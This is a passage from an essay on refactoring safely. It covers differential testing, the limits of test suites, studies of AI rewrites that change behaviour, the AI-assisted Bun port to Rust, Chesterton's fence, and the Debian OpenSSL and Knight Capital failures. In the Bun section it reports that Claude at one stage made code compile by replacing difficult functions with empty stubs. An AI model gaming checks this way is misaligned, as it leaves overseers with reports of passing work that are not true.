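The programmer gives Scientist the old code, called the control, and the new code, called the candidate. When a user's request reaches this code, the library can run both versions, in random order. GitHub's Jesse Toth explains in CIO's *GitHub’s Scientist puts Ruby rewrites to the test* that the library always returns the control's result. A wrong answer from the candidate therefore never reaches the user. The library records whether the two results matched, how long each version took, and any error the candidate raised. Programmers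 can define what counts as a match, for instance to accept the same items in a different order, and can have the library ignore known mismatches.

Jorge Manrubia used Scientist when he reworked how the email service HEY takes in messages. HEY receives millions of emails a day, and he worried about faults ranging from a missing warning to marking legitimate mail as spam on a large scale. Nobody could write enough tests by hand to cover the variety in a day of real email.

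The method suits code that only reads and calculates. If the lender ran two versions of `process` on the same account, the bank would debit the customer twice, so the programmer would have to separate the calculation from the debit and compare only the fees. A person also has to investigate any mismatch, because the new version may have corrected an old mistake.

### From passing tests to preserved behaviour

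When every test passes after a refactoring, the programmer knows only that the outputs the tests check haven't changed for the inputs the tests supply, in the environment where they ran. To conclude that the program's behaviour is the same, the programmer also has to assume that the tests check every output that matters, that their inputs represent real use, and that the environment will stay as it was during the tests.

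One failure is enough to show that two programs behave differently, without any of these assumptions. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also treat a finite run without a discrepancy as weaker evidence than a discrepancy. Better testing tools can't remove the problem completely, because a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. Mathematicians can prove that particular pairs do, but few programmers who inherit a billing system have such a proof.

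### Outputs that the tests don't check

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, it no longer matters what its developers promise in the documentation, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". This became known as Hyrum's law. Observable behaviour includes things few people think of as output, such as the order of a list of results, the wording of an error message, or how long a reply takes.

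Even `late_fee` has an output of this kind. If a programmer replaces its body with the one-line version from the discussion of coverage, which multiplies the usual fee by zero on day 30, all five tests still pass. But for a customer who is exactly 30 days late, the original returns the whole number `0` and the new version returns the decimal `0.0`. The two are equal in Python, so a test that checks for 0 passes with either. They print differently, though. If the program that prints the lender's letters discards any letter with the line `Fee: 0`, these customers will start receiving demands for £0.0.

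In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) found 13 bugs in Rope, a tool that refactors Python code automatically. One caused a similar problem in a program with its own kind of list, which converted each piece of text added to it into a `Word` object. Rope removed a method that seemed only to pass items along, so Python used its built-in method of the same name, which skips the conversion. The program still ran without an error, and the list still contained "hello" and "world", but as ordinary text. A test that compared the list with those two words would have passed before and after the refactoring.

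Oliveira and colleagues also count timing as part of observable behaviour, and most test suites hardly check it. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to make existing code faster without changing what it did, and used hidden checks to compare results, errors, printed text and exit codes with the original's. In 208 of 1,080 attempts, the agent's version passed every check but ran slower than the original. One program for reading images became about thirty times slower. Other properties, such as the unpredictability of a secret key, are even harder to test. In 2006, a maintainer removed code that looked like a mistake from Debian's version of a security library, and the keys it generated became predictable.

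Almost any edit changes something, if only the running time by a microsecond, so a programmer who took Hyrum's law literally could never refactor. Programmers have to decide which outputs matter, and how well they can do that depends on who uses the code. If `late_fee` has three callers, all at the same company, a programmer can read all three, but the maintainer of a public library can't read the code of thousands of strangers. *SemaDiff* cites an earlier finding that nearly 80 per cent of the changes that broke client programs were refactorings of an interface.

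### Inputs that the tests don't try

Even if the tests check everything that matters, the result still depends on the inputs. If the inputs come from real use, we can work out how much a passing run proves.

Let *p* be the fraction of real calls on which the new version differs from the old. If a programmer compares the two versions on *n* calls, picked independently and at random from real use, the chance of finding no mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.003, this is about 5 per cent, and it is lower for any higher *p*. So 1,000 calls without a mismatch rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but the versions could still differ on almost 3,000 calls in every million.

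The limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so getting it down to one in a million takes about three million calls without a mismatch. A service like HEY could collect these in a few days by running both versions side by side. The calls would not be fully independent, though, because one company may send the same newsletter to 50,000 people. A few days in the middle of a month would also include no end-of-month processing.

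Programmers who write characterization tests have usually looked at the code, so the inputs they choose reach rare cases much more efficiently than random ones. Suppose one bill in 2,000 is exactly 30 days late. A random sample of 1,000 bills would contain no such bill about 61 per cent of the time, but a programmer who has seen the branch needs only one test. However, because the inputs are hand-picked, passing tests of `late_fee`, however many there are, can't be used to estimate or set a limit on how many real customers would see a different fee.

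Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often existing tests miss a change in behaviour. They asked six language models to rewrite 364 Python programs from three public collections. Each model rewrote each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, for a total of 4,368 rewrites. The models were told to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

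Dristi and Dwyer checked the rewrites with differential fuzzing. They ran the old and new versions on the same automatically generated inputs, 1,000 for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions, and classed a rewrite as non-equivalent if even one output differed. After they excluded rewrites that wouldn't compile or took too long, 3,538 remained. Of these, 933 were non-equivalent, with the share ranging from 19 per cent for GPT-4o to 35 per cent for Codestral. Of those 933 rewrites, 202 (21.65 per cent) passed every test that came with the collections.

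| Collection | Tests per program | Rewrites analysed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |

APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed slightly more of the faults. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the extra tests mostly follow the same paths through the code. The programs in APPS are also more complicated, so there is more for the tests to cover.

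A programmer looking at a passing suite wants to know what share of the rewrites that pass are faulty. If all 2,605 equivalent rewrites passed, then 2,807 passed in total, and 202 of them, about 7 per cent, had changed the program's behaviour. In general, if a fraction *f* of rewrites is faulty and the tests miss a fraction *m* of the faulty ones, the faulty share of the passing ones is *fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*). With *m* still at 21.65 per cent but only 5 per cent of rewrites faulty, that share would be about 1 per cent. So a passing suite is stronger evidence when it follows careful work, provided *m* stays the same. It may not, because the faults that a careful programmer leaves behind are likely to be the subtle ones.

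Most of the six models date from 2023 and 2024, and each had one attempt at a rewrite and couldn't run it. The 19 to 35 per cent is therefore very weak evidence about the agents that programmers use now. The 21.65 per cent mainly reflects the test suites, which haven't changed. It may be too low, since 2,000 generated inputs can also miss a difference, or too high, since fuzzing may find differences on inputs that nobody would ever supply.

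*FrontierRefactor*, from October 2026, tested more recent agents. Six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each of 60 tasks three times, and 774 of the 1,080 attempts passed the hidden behaviour checks. Pass rates ranged from 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the agents edited code in place, 86.5 per cent of attempts passed. When they rewrote it in another language, 65.0 per cent passed on modules, which were typically a couple of hundred lines long, and 32.6 per cent passed on packages of around 1,400 lines.

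These figures aren't comparable with the older ones, because the programs were larger and a single failed check meant the whole attempt failed. One agent rewrote code that handles network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, failing only on obscure rules about dividing a network into parts. Wang and colleagues didn't report how many of the failed attempts would have passed the projects' own tests, so we can't use their results to update the miss rate. The results do show that current agents still change behaviour fairly often when told not to. Agents also have many opportunities to do so. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 per cent of the changes agents committed to Java projects were explicitly intended as refactoring.

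People also introduce faults when they refactor, but there is less evidence on how often. *SemaDiff* cites a survey in which 77 per cent of the Microsoft developers who responded associated refactoring with subtle bugs and lost functionality. That figure measures how many developers held this opinion, not how often faults occurred. Horikawa and colleagues cite work by Bavota and others which found that refactorings are especially error-prone when they involve inheritance, which `TestableRun` uses to borrow `process` from `OverdueRun`. Neither source gives a rate to compare with those for the models.

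Gheyi and colleagues cite a study by Rachatasumrit and Kim, which found that many developers' test suites don't adequately exercise the methods and fields that a refactoring changed. If no test runs a changed method, the suite will miss every fault in it. A coverage report shows in minutes which methods no test runs, and such simple checks are worth making. TDD MOOC cites a 2014 study that attributed 58 per cent of catastrophic failures to trivial mistakes or to faults that a test could expose just by running each statement.

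### Surroundings that change

Tests also run in an environment that may differ from the one where the program is used. A programmer's laptop may have a newer version of a library than the company's server, or a test database with 40 customers where the real one has 4 million. Programs also often have a debug build, with extra checks for the programmers, and a release build without them. A suite that passes on one build doesn't guarantee that the other behaves the same way.

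Running both versions on live traffic avoids most of this, because the comparison takes place in the real environment. However, it covers only the conditions during the trial. If the bank later changes the format of its account numbers, the new code may fail where the old code would have worked, even though the two versions agreed on every call in the trial.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

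In May 2026, a very large test suite supported a complete rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory themselves, and it kept having crashes and memory leaks. Some of these would be impossible in Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to move all 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, to Rust in 11 days.

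Sumner discloses that he has a stake in the story. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. He had also written the first version of Bun himself, over a year, without AI.

Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the original's structure and behaviour, and left improvements for later. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy translated it, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another made corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the translator's reasoning. Sumner watched for problems and changed the instructions when he found one. At one stage, for example, Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

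The tests were in TypeScript and ran Bun from the outside, so they worked on both versions. Sumner gives figures for three platforms. On each, the suite made between 1.0 and 1.4 million checks in roughly 57,000 to 61,000 tests. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. At least one test failed because the new version was better. It gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and was written to pass only if Bun reported an error, but the Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file.

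The suite eventually passed on every platform, and Sumner merged the new code on 14 May. Programmers had chosen the million checks, often many to a feature, and presumably in part because of bugs they had already met. If the checks had instead been independent calls drawn from real use, passing them all would have limited the mismatch rate to about three in a million.

By 8 July, people had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Sumner explains four, each of which went undetected because of a type of gap described above.

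- The interactive update command printed the name of a package called `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. The tests can't have checked that text.
- Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes. The old version had ignored the last byte.
- Large projects ran out of room for file names. The Zig code had space for 8.4 million long names and the port for only 270,272, because Claude had put in the number 64 as a temporary value and nobody had replaced it. A comment next to the number said that it was a stand-in.
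- A feature that reloads a web page when its code changes broke in some release builds but worked in debug builds. The port had put a necessary step inside a Rust check called `debug_assert!`, and the compiler leaves such checks out of release builds, along with everything inside them. The Zig equivalent runs in every build.

According to Sumner, most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. A reader is likely to miss this kind of mistake too, although a reader could have learned something from the comment beside the number 64 that no test showed.

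Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. But those nineteen are only the regressions known by early July, when most users hadn't yet received the Rust version. Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed any change except a faster start.

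The port is strong evidence that a good test suite can support a change that nobody could review line by line, but weaker evidence about code that nobody understands. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three conditions for repeating it: a willingness to spend a lot on the AI without knowing how well it will work, an extremely robust test suite, and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Sumner spent three hours working out the translation rules with Claude before it wrote anything, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and could judge whether the reviewers' objections were right. He and his team find the Rust code easy to follow because it closely resembles the Zig code they already knew.

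## Chesterton's fence and the removal of puzzling code

Most puzzling code, such as the branch that waives the late fee at exactly 30 days, has no comment like the one beside Bun's number 64. A programmer who follows Chesterton's rule has to find out some other way what such code is for before deleting it.

### What Chesterton wrote

G. K. Chesterton set out the rule in "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in his 1929 book *The Thing*, while defending the family home against social reformers. He imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer doesn't see the use of it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. "I may allow you to destroy it," he says, but only when the first reformer can come back and say that he does see the use of it.

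Chesterton's rule forbids removal only by someone who can't say what the fence is for, though people often cite it as a reason to leave old things alone. Knowing the fence's use entitles a reformer to argue for removal but doesn't settle the argument, since Chesterton says only that he "may" then allow it. He mentions three findings that could settle it: the fence's purposes were bad from the start, they have become bad since, or the fence no longer serves them.

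Chesterton also treats two questions as one. He first says the reformer must see the use of the fence, which sounds like a question about what it does now. A few lines later, he says the reformer must know how it arose and what purposes people meant it to serve, which is a question about history. The answers will often agree for a fence in a field, but they can easily differ for code. The shop charged £4 to deliver an order of exactly £50 because of a programmer's mistake, but the accounts office had built its monthly refunds around that charge. The £9 charge for one group of islands may have had an excellent reason when somebody wrote it, but may now only overcharge the islanders.

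A programmer investigates a piece of code's history by asking its author or searching old letters and bug reports, and its present use by reading the code that calls it, logging when it runs, or switching it off. Whether removing the code does harm depends only on its present use, but knowing its history helps the programmer decide what to check. Someone who learns that the £9 came from a courier's contract will check what the courier charges today, which they would not have thought to do from testing the shop's own program.

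### The argument and the objections to it

Chesterton's case rests on the premises that people build things like fences for reasons, that those reasons often still hold, and that asking about them is less trouble than a mistaken removal.

Chesterton argues that someone must have had a reason for building the fence, since fences don't grow and sleepwalkers don't build them. But a fence takes a day's digging, while a programmer can add a line of code in seconds, paste it in with forty others, or forget to remove it after debugging. A line's existence is therefore weaker evidence of a purpose. Read strictly, Chesterton's rule forbids removing a line that was added by accident, because the programmer must first see its use and it has none. It is more sensible to accept an explanation of how the line got there. A programmer who finds that a colleague added it while debugging and then forgot it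 knows why it is there, which is what Chesterton wanted the reformer to learn.

Many reasons for puzzling code also expire. Contracts end, and other software's faults that programmers worked around are later fixed. This is consistent with Chesterton's argument, because a person has to know the reason to tell whether it has expired. The original reason is more likely to have expired in older code, but other people have also had more time to come to depend on that code.

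A more general complaint is that the rule favours existing code. Someone who wants to delete a line has to explain it, but whoever added it may have explained nothing, so a program whose maintainers follow the rule strictly will fill up with lines that nobody can justify or remove. This bias is partly defensible, since the program has survived years of use with the line and has no such record without it. The rest of the bias is a good argument for making programmers write down their reasons when they add code, but that doesn't help with existing code, which can be a large burden to keep.

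The premise about time and effort is the easiest to challenge, because enquiry can take days and still fail. It is also the only premise a programmer can check with arithmetic.

### How much enquiry is worth

Suppose deleting a puzzling piece of code would shorten the current job by 10 hours. There is a 5 per cent chance that somebody needs the code, in which case deleting it would require 400 hours of repairs. The programmer can leave the code alone, delete it at once, or find out whether anyone needs it and delete it only if nobody does. The table shows the average gain in hours for each option, before subtracting the time spent investigating.

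| Cost of a wrong removal | Leave it | Delete it at once | Find out first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 hours | 0 | 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| 20 hours | 0 | 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |

If a mistake would lose the programmer 400 hours, the best choice without investigating is to leave the part alone, so investigating is worth up to 9.5 hours. If the programmer can undo a mistake in 20 hours, deleting the part immediately gains 9 hours on average, so investigating is worth only half an hour.

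The value of enquiry stops rising once the danger is great enough, because the programmer can always leave the part alone. If a mistake would lose the programmer 4,000 hours, enquiry is still worth only 9.5 hours. When a part is dangerous to remove and removing it would gain little, it is often sensible to leave it alone without investigating it.

These figures depend on the enquiry giving the right answer. Suppose instead that it wrongly clears a fraction *q* of the parts that somebody needs. With 400 hours at stake, its value falls to 9.5 − 19.5*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is about 0.49. So if an adviser would clear half of the parts that people need, the programmer does better to ignore the advice and leave the code alone, even if getting the advice takes no time.

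### Trial removal

The second row of the table explains why programmers often remove a part as a trial instead of researching it. They switch it off in a way they can easily reverse and wait for complaints. System administrators call this a scream test.

The shop could try it with the £9 charge, first making the program log every order that triggers the charge. If there are any, a programmer adds a switch that turns the charge off, so the islanders pay the usual £4. If the courier still bills £9, the accounts will soon show a shortfall of £5 a parcel, and someone can turn the charge back on in a minute. If nothing has gone wrong after, say, a full year, which allows for any annual settlement with the courier, the programmer deletes both the line and the switch.

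This only partly satisfies Chesterton's demand, because the programmer learns something about what the charge does now but perhaps nothing about why it exists. That is often enough if any harm becomes visible soon and switching the part back on repairs it. Programmers normally keep every earlier version of their code, so they can recover a deleted line, but they can't undo what the program did while the line was missing.

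Much depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If the trial catches 90 per cent of mistakes, which lose 20 hours each, and the other 10 per cent go unnoticed until they have lost 400, the average mistake loses 58 hours. Deleting the part on trial then gains 10 − 0.05 × 58 = 7.1 hours, and finding out first is worth 2.4 hours instead of half an hour.

### Two identical lines in Debian's OpenSSL

In the best-known case of a harmful removal, the programmer asked before removing the code. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library, and volunteers for Debian, a free operating system, distribute their own slightly altered version of it. OpenSSL needs random numbers to make secret keys. It collects unpredictable data, for instance from the operating system, mixes the data into a pool, and computes random numbers from the pool.

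In April 2006, Richard Kettlewell asked Debian to silence some warnings about OpenSSL from Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program and reports when it uses memory before anything has been written there. Such use is usually a mistake. The warnings also appeared when programmers checked other programs that used OpenSSL, which made real faults harder to find. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's copy of the library, traced them to two places in one file. Both contained the instruction `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, which mixes the contents of a block of memory named `buf` into the pool.

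On 1 May, Roeckx wrote to an OpenSSL mailing list, quoted the two lines and suggested disabling both. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reprints the exchange. Roeckx wrote that he had no idea what effect this would have on the random number generator, except that the pool might receive less entropy (unpredictability). Someone with an openssl.org address replied that the memory in question didn't contribute much: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person, from outside the project, reported that the warnings had gone when he tried a build option, but that option switches off only one of the two lines.

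The second line was in the function that supplies random numbers, where `buf` is the space where the caller wants the numbers put. OpenSSL mixed in whatever was already in that space. An OpenSSL developer explained in *The perils of security tools* that this could do no harm and might do some good. The first line was in the function that adds data to the pool, where `buf` holds the unpredictable data itself. Hudson (2008) wrote in *The actual change* that the second line was safe to remove and the first "most certainly was not". He admitted that he had missed the difference when he first read the change.

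With the first line gone, programs kept passing unpredictable data to OpenSSL, and OpenSSL discarded it. OpenSSL also has a safeguard that refuses to supply numbers when the pool has received too little data, but Cox points out that the code still counted the discarded data, so the safeguard never triggered. The process number, which the operating system gives to each running program, was almost the only thing that still varied from one run to the next. On these systems it could be anything from 0 to 32,767, though the Debian Wiki excludes 0 because it belongs to the core of the operating system. There were therefore only about 32,767 possible keys for a given kind of processor, type of key and length. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports that an attacker could generate all of them in hours or days and then look up the secret half of any key in use.

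Weimer (2008) announced the fault on 13 May 2008 in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. He dated the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006, although Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) shows that Roeckx had closed the request in May 2006 with an earlier version. By Weimer's date, the fault lasted almost 20 months.

Roeckx followed Chesterton's rule, which requires a person to say what a thing is for, but he was wrong about one of the two lines. By his own account he didn't know what they did, so he asked, and he came back with the explanation that they added a little unpredictability from leftover memory. This was true only of the second line. Cox thinks the developers probably answered without looking up which lines Roeckx meant. He adds that the names of the two functions might have helped, and that a proper review of the changed file would likely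 have exposed the mistake. When a reader objected that "if it helps with debugging" might have meant a temporary change, Cox agreed that it could be read that way.

An explanation of what a line is for also implies what will happen without it, and Roeckx could have tested that. If both lines had added only leftover memory, disabling them would not have stopped the generator from responding to data that a program supplied on purpose, but it did.

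### A test that only the purpose suggests

Every key that the faulty version made encrypted and decrypted correctly, and Cox judged that the stream of numbers from any one run would have passed every randomness test he could imagine. But two unrelated users had a fair chance of getting the same stream.

A characterization test might have failed, but it would not have helped much. Suppose a programmer had held constant the data going into the pool, the process number and the contents of the memory, and recorded the numbers that came out. Removing the first line would have changed those numbers, but so would removing the harmless second line. A programmer who meant to change what enters the pool would have expected the numbers to change, and would probably have updated the expected values and carried on.

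A better test makes many keys and checks that no two match. If every process number is equally likely, about 213 keys give an even chance of a match. That many keys form 213 × 212 ÷ 2 = 22,578 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching, so there are 0.69 matches on average. The chance of no match is about e^−0.69, or one half. With 500 keys, the chance of at least one match is about 98 per cent.

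The estimate of 213 applies only if the keys come from many machines or from scattered times. A single long-running program would have kept producing different keys, because its pool changed each time it drew numbers. A script that started a new program for each key would usually have produced different keys too, because Linux normally assigns process numbers in order and reuses one only after going through the whole range. In the keys that Yilek and colleagues collected from web servers, low process numbers were only slightly more common than high ones, so 213 is a reasonable estimate for keys of one type and length made by unrelated people on similar machines.

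Someone who didn't know that the line existed to give different people different keys would probably have had no reason to write this test. Even with that knowledge, the test wasn't obvious. Cox, who understood the fault thoroughly, wrote a week after the announcement that he couldn't think of a plausible test that would have found it. Nearly three years later, a reader proposed a test that would generate 100,000 keys and examine them statistically.

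Some people ran into repeated keys by accident. According to a chat log that another reader posted under Cox's article, Luciano Bello, who discovered the fault, had needed a lot of prime numbers and noticed that some came up more than once. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes finding the fault nearly a year before the announcement and not reporting it. *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) is another first-hand account, beginning in March 2008 at a web-hosting company. Those 20 months can be seen as an unplanned trial removal in which a few people noticed the harm, but not all of them reported it.

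The effects of the change were also hard to undo. Debian could restore the line quickly, but every weak key stayed weak until its owner replaced it, even on a computer with the repaired software. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months after the announcement, 30 per cent of the servers that had weak keys at the start of the survey still had them.

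Debian continued to leave out the second line. Its December 2010 patch disabled the line beside a comment explaining that it uses the supplied memory as a small source of entropy and may cause warnings. Chesterton's rule allows this removal because the programmers could say what the line was for. Some people still objected, citing a demonstration in which a program starts copies of itself until process numbers are reused, then compares the random numbers that two copies with the same process number receive. Roeckx (2013), in *Valgrind patch leftovers*, answered that there was nothing wrong with the patch. If the line did help to give such copies different random numbers, it still had a use that its comment didn't mention.

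### Knight Capital and the code left in place

The calculation above gave leaving a part alone a value of zero. But Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 partly because it had left old code in place, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

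Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a running count of the shares already traded to determine when to stop. In 2005, Knight moved that count to an earlier part of the program. Power Peg would no longer stop if it ran, but nobody noticed because Knight didn't retest it.

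In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could not detect when an order was complete. It sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

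The old code was only one of several causes. Seven of the eight servers worked correctly, a second technician might have noticed the problem on the eighth, and a new flag would not have activated Power Peg. The SEC also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

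Chesterton's rule would have let Knight delete the code at any time in those nine years, since the firm knew what Power Peg had been for. People also use the fence to defend leaving alone anything that isn't causing trouble, and Knight's case counts against that looser habit. Unused code is easy to break because nobody runs it, and the calculation should include avoiding this risk in the gain from removal. Even if Knight had put the chance of such an accident at only 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss would have been $46,000 a year, enough to pay for a careful deletion.

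### Unexplained lines in code an AI wrote

Chesterton could assume that a person had a reason for putting up the fence. That assumption may be false when an AI system wrote the code. Suppose an agent has written a program that requests prices from a courier's website and waits two seconds before retrying a failed request. The line that makes it wait could have come about in at least four ways, and the questions a programmer can usefully ask depend on which it was.

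There may be a recorded reason. Perhaps the person who instructed the agent mentioned that the courier blocks anyone who retries within a second, or perhaps the session log shows that the agent read this in the courier's documentation. The programmer can then proceed as with human code, by finding the record and checking that the reason still holds. A comment that the agent wrote beside the line is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any line. Asking a model today has the same weakness. A model in a new session has no memory of writing the code, so unless it can consult the log, it can only read the line and suggest what such a line is usually for. People gave Roeckx an answer of this kind, and it was wrong about the line that mattered.

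The agent may instead have kept the line because a score improved. It might have tried waits of zero, one, two and five seconds and kept the one that passed the most tests. The history is then short and complete, but it doesn't explain why two seconds did better. The programmer has to repeat the comparison, with and without the wait, often enough to rule out luck. This is harder in a program that trains a model, because the results vary from run to run. It also helps to check what the score measured. If the tests used an imitation of the courier's website that restarted every two seconds, the wait helped in the tests but may do nothing for the shop.

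A third possibility is that the pause is a copied habit. Language models learn from existing code, and many programs pause before they retry, often to give an overloaded server time to recover. The programmer can ask what the pause is normally for and whether that situation exists in this program. A courier's website may well become overloaded. If the agent had put the same pause before rereading a file on the shop's own computer, the usual reason would not apply, though there might be another.

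Finally, the line may be an accident. The agent may have added the wait while chasing a fault that turned out to lie elsewhere, or it may have needed some number and picked two. If the session log survives, the programmer may find the abandoned attempt there. If not, research into the line's history can't establish whether the wait never had a reason or the reason was lost. The programmer can still find out what the wait does now by removing it on trial and counting failed requests for a week, since a missing price is easy to notice and the shop can request it again.

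The programmer usually won't know at the start which of the four applies. Searching the instructions and the log takes minutes if somebody kept them, so it makes sense to do that first and to experiment if the search finds nothing. AI can also make the experiments faster. In the reversible case above, finding out was worth only half an hour. Most people would need longer than that to set up a comparison, but an agent might run one in ten minutes. That makes more lines worth investigating, as long as the agent reports what happened when it ran the program and not what it expected to happen.

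## What it is to understand why code is as it is

A programmer can find out whether the two-second wait still helps by taking it out for a week and counting the failed requests. If they find the courier's rule against quick retries, they can also say when the shop could do without the wait, for instance if it changed couriers. People lack this second kind of knowledge when they complain that they don't understand why code is as it is.

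### What a feature depends on

Understanding why a feature is there means knowing what it depends on. Suppose `late_fee` returns 0 at exactly 30 days because the monthly billing run adds its own late fee that day, and the branch stops customers from paying twice. Somebody at the lender who discovers this can say that the branch would test for day 28 if the billing run added its fee on day 28, and that the branch would be unnecessary if the billing run added no fee.

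This definition comes from the philosophy of science. In *Explanation*, James Woodward argues that explanations work by conveying patterns of dependence, which people can often check by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. He gave the full theory in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's title captures its central claim that causation and explanation rest on the possibility of intervening.

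An older theory, whose best-known advocate was Carl Hempel, treats an explanation as a deduction from a law of nature. Woodward uses some stock examples against it. In one, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so Jones won't become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills explain nothing, because Jones would not have become pregnant without them either. Another example is a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length. Only the calculation from the height is an explanation, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, while moving the light would change the shadow without changing the pole.

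Code has the same asymmetry. A reader who sees fees of 16, 16, 0 and 16 for days 28 to 31 can deduce that the function treats day 30 specially. But the fees depend on the branch, and the branch depends on the billing run, so the fees can't explain why the branch is there. The programmer presumably wrote the branch to produce the 0, but the 0 would be the same whatever their reason for wanting it.

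A full record of what happened isn't enough for understanding either. Woodward points out that we could know the path of every molecule in a gas without knowing which other starting conditions lead to the same pressure. Similarly, a debugger can list every instruction that ran for one customer without showing which other delays would have produced the same fee.

### Being told the reason and understanding it

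A billing clerk may know how to operate the monthly program, including what to do when it stops halfway. A programmer with a passing characterization test knows that the fee on day 30 is 0. Neither can tell from that knowledge whether the exemption should be kept in a new billing system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why, but what people understand is usually a set of connections.

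A programmer who has been told why code is as it is may still not understand why. Alison Hills, in her 2016 paper "Understanding Why", argues that a person can know from a reliable source why something is so and still not understand why. For her, understanding requires being able to follow an explanation and give one in your own words, to work from the reason to the thing it explains and back, and to do the same in similar cases.

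Suppose a newcomer can repeat the comment "Day 30: billing run adds its own fee". If they also understand it, they will change the branch when the billing run moves to day 28, without being told to. They will also look for a second charge on day 45 if they find an unexplained exemption on that day in another program. In a related proposal, Strevens (2024) holds that a correct explanation produces understanding only in someone who grasps it, and that grasping a property means being able to recognize instances of it.

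Philosophers disagree about what sort of abilities these are. Many regard them as know-how, like the ability to swim. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, replies that they are the same cognitive abilities people use in ordinary knowledge of facts. The dispute has some practical interest, because people rarely learn to swim from a manual. If Sullivan is right, there is less reason to doubt that a well-written document could give a careful reader understanding.

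Feeling that you understand something is a poor test of whether you do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The people who discussed Debian's two lines in 2006 had an explanation that satisfied them, but it was wrong about one of the lines. Questioning the person is a better test. In *What's the Point of Understanding?*, Michael Hannon (2019) argues that people have the concept of understanding why in order to pick out good explainers, which is what a team wants to do when it asks who understands the billing code.

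### The theory of a program

Decades before Hills's paper, *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, applied a similar idea to whole programs. Naur held that programming mainly produces knowledge in the programmers, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

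According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in its documentation:

- They can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with. At the lender, they could say which event in the life of a loan each part of `OverdueRun` handles, and also which events the program ignores.
- They can explain why each part is as it is. They may cite a design rule, but somebody still has to judge that the rule applies here, and Naur thought that this judgement always rests on the programmer's direct knowledge.
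- They can respond constructively when somebody wants the program to do something new, because they see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.

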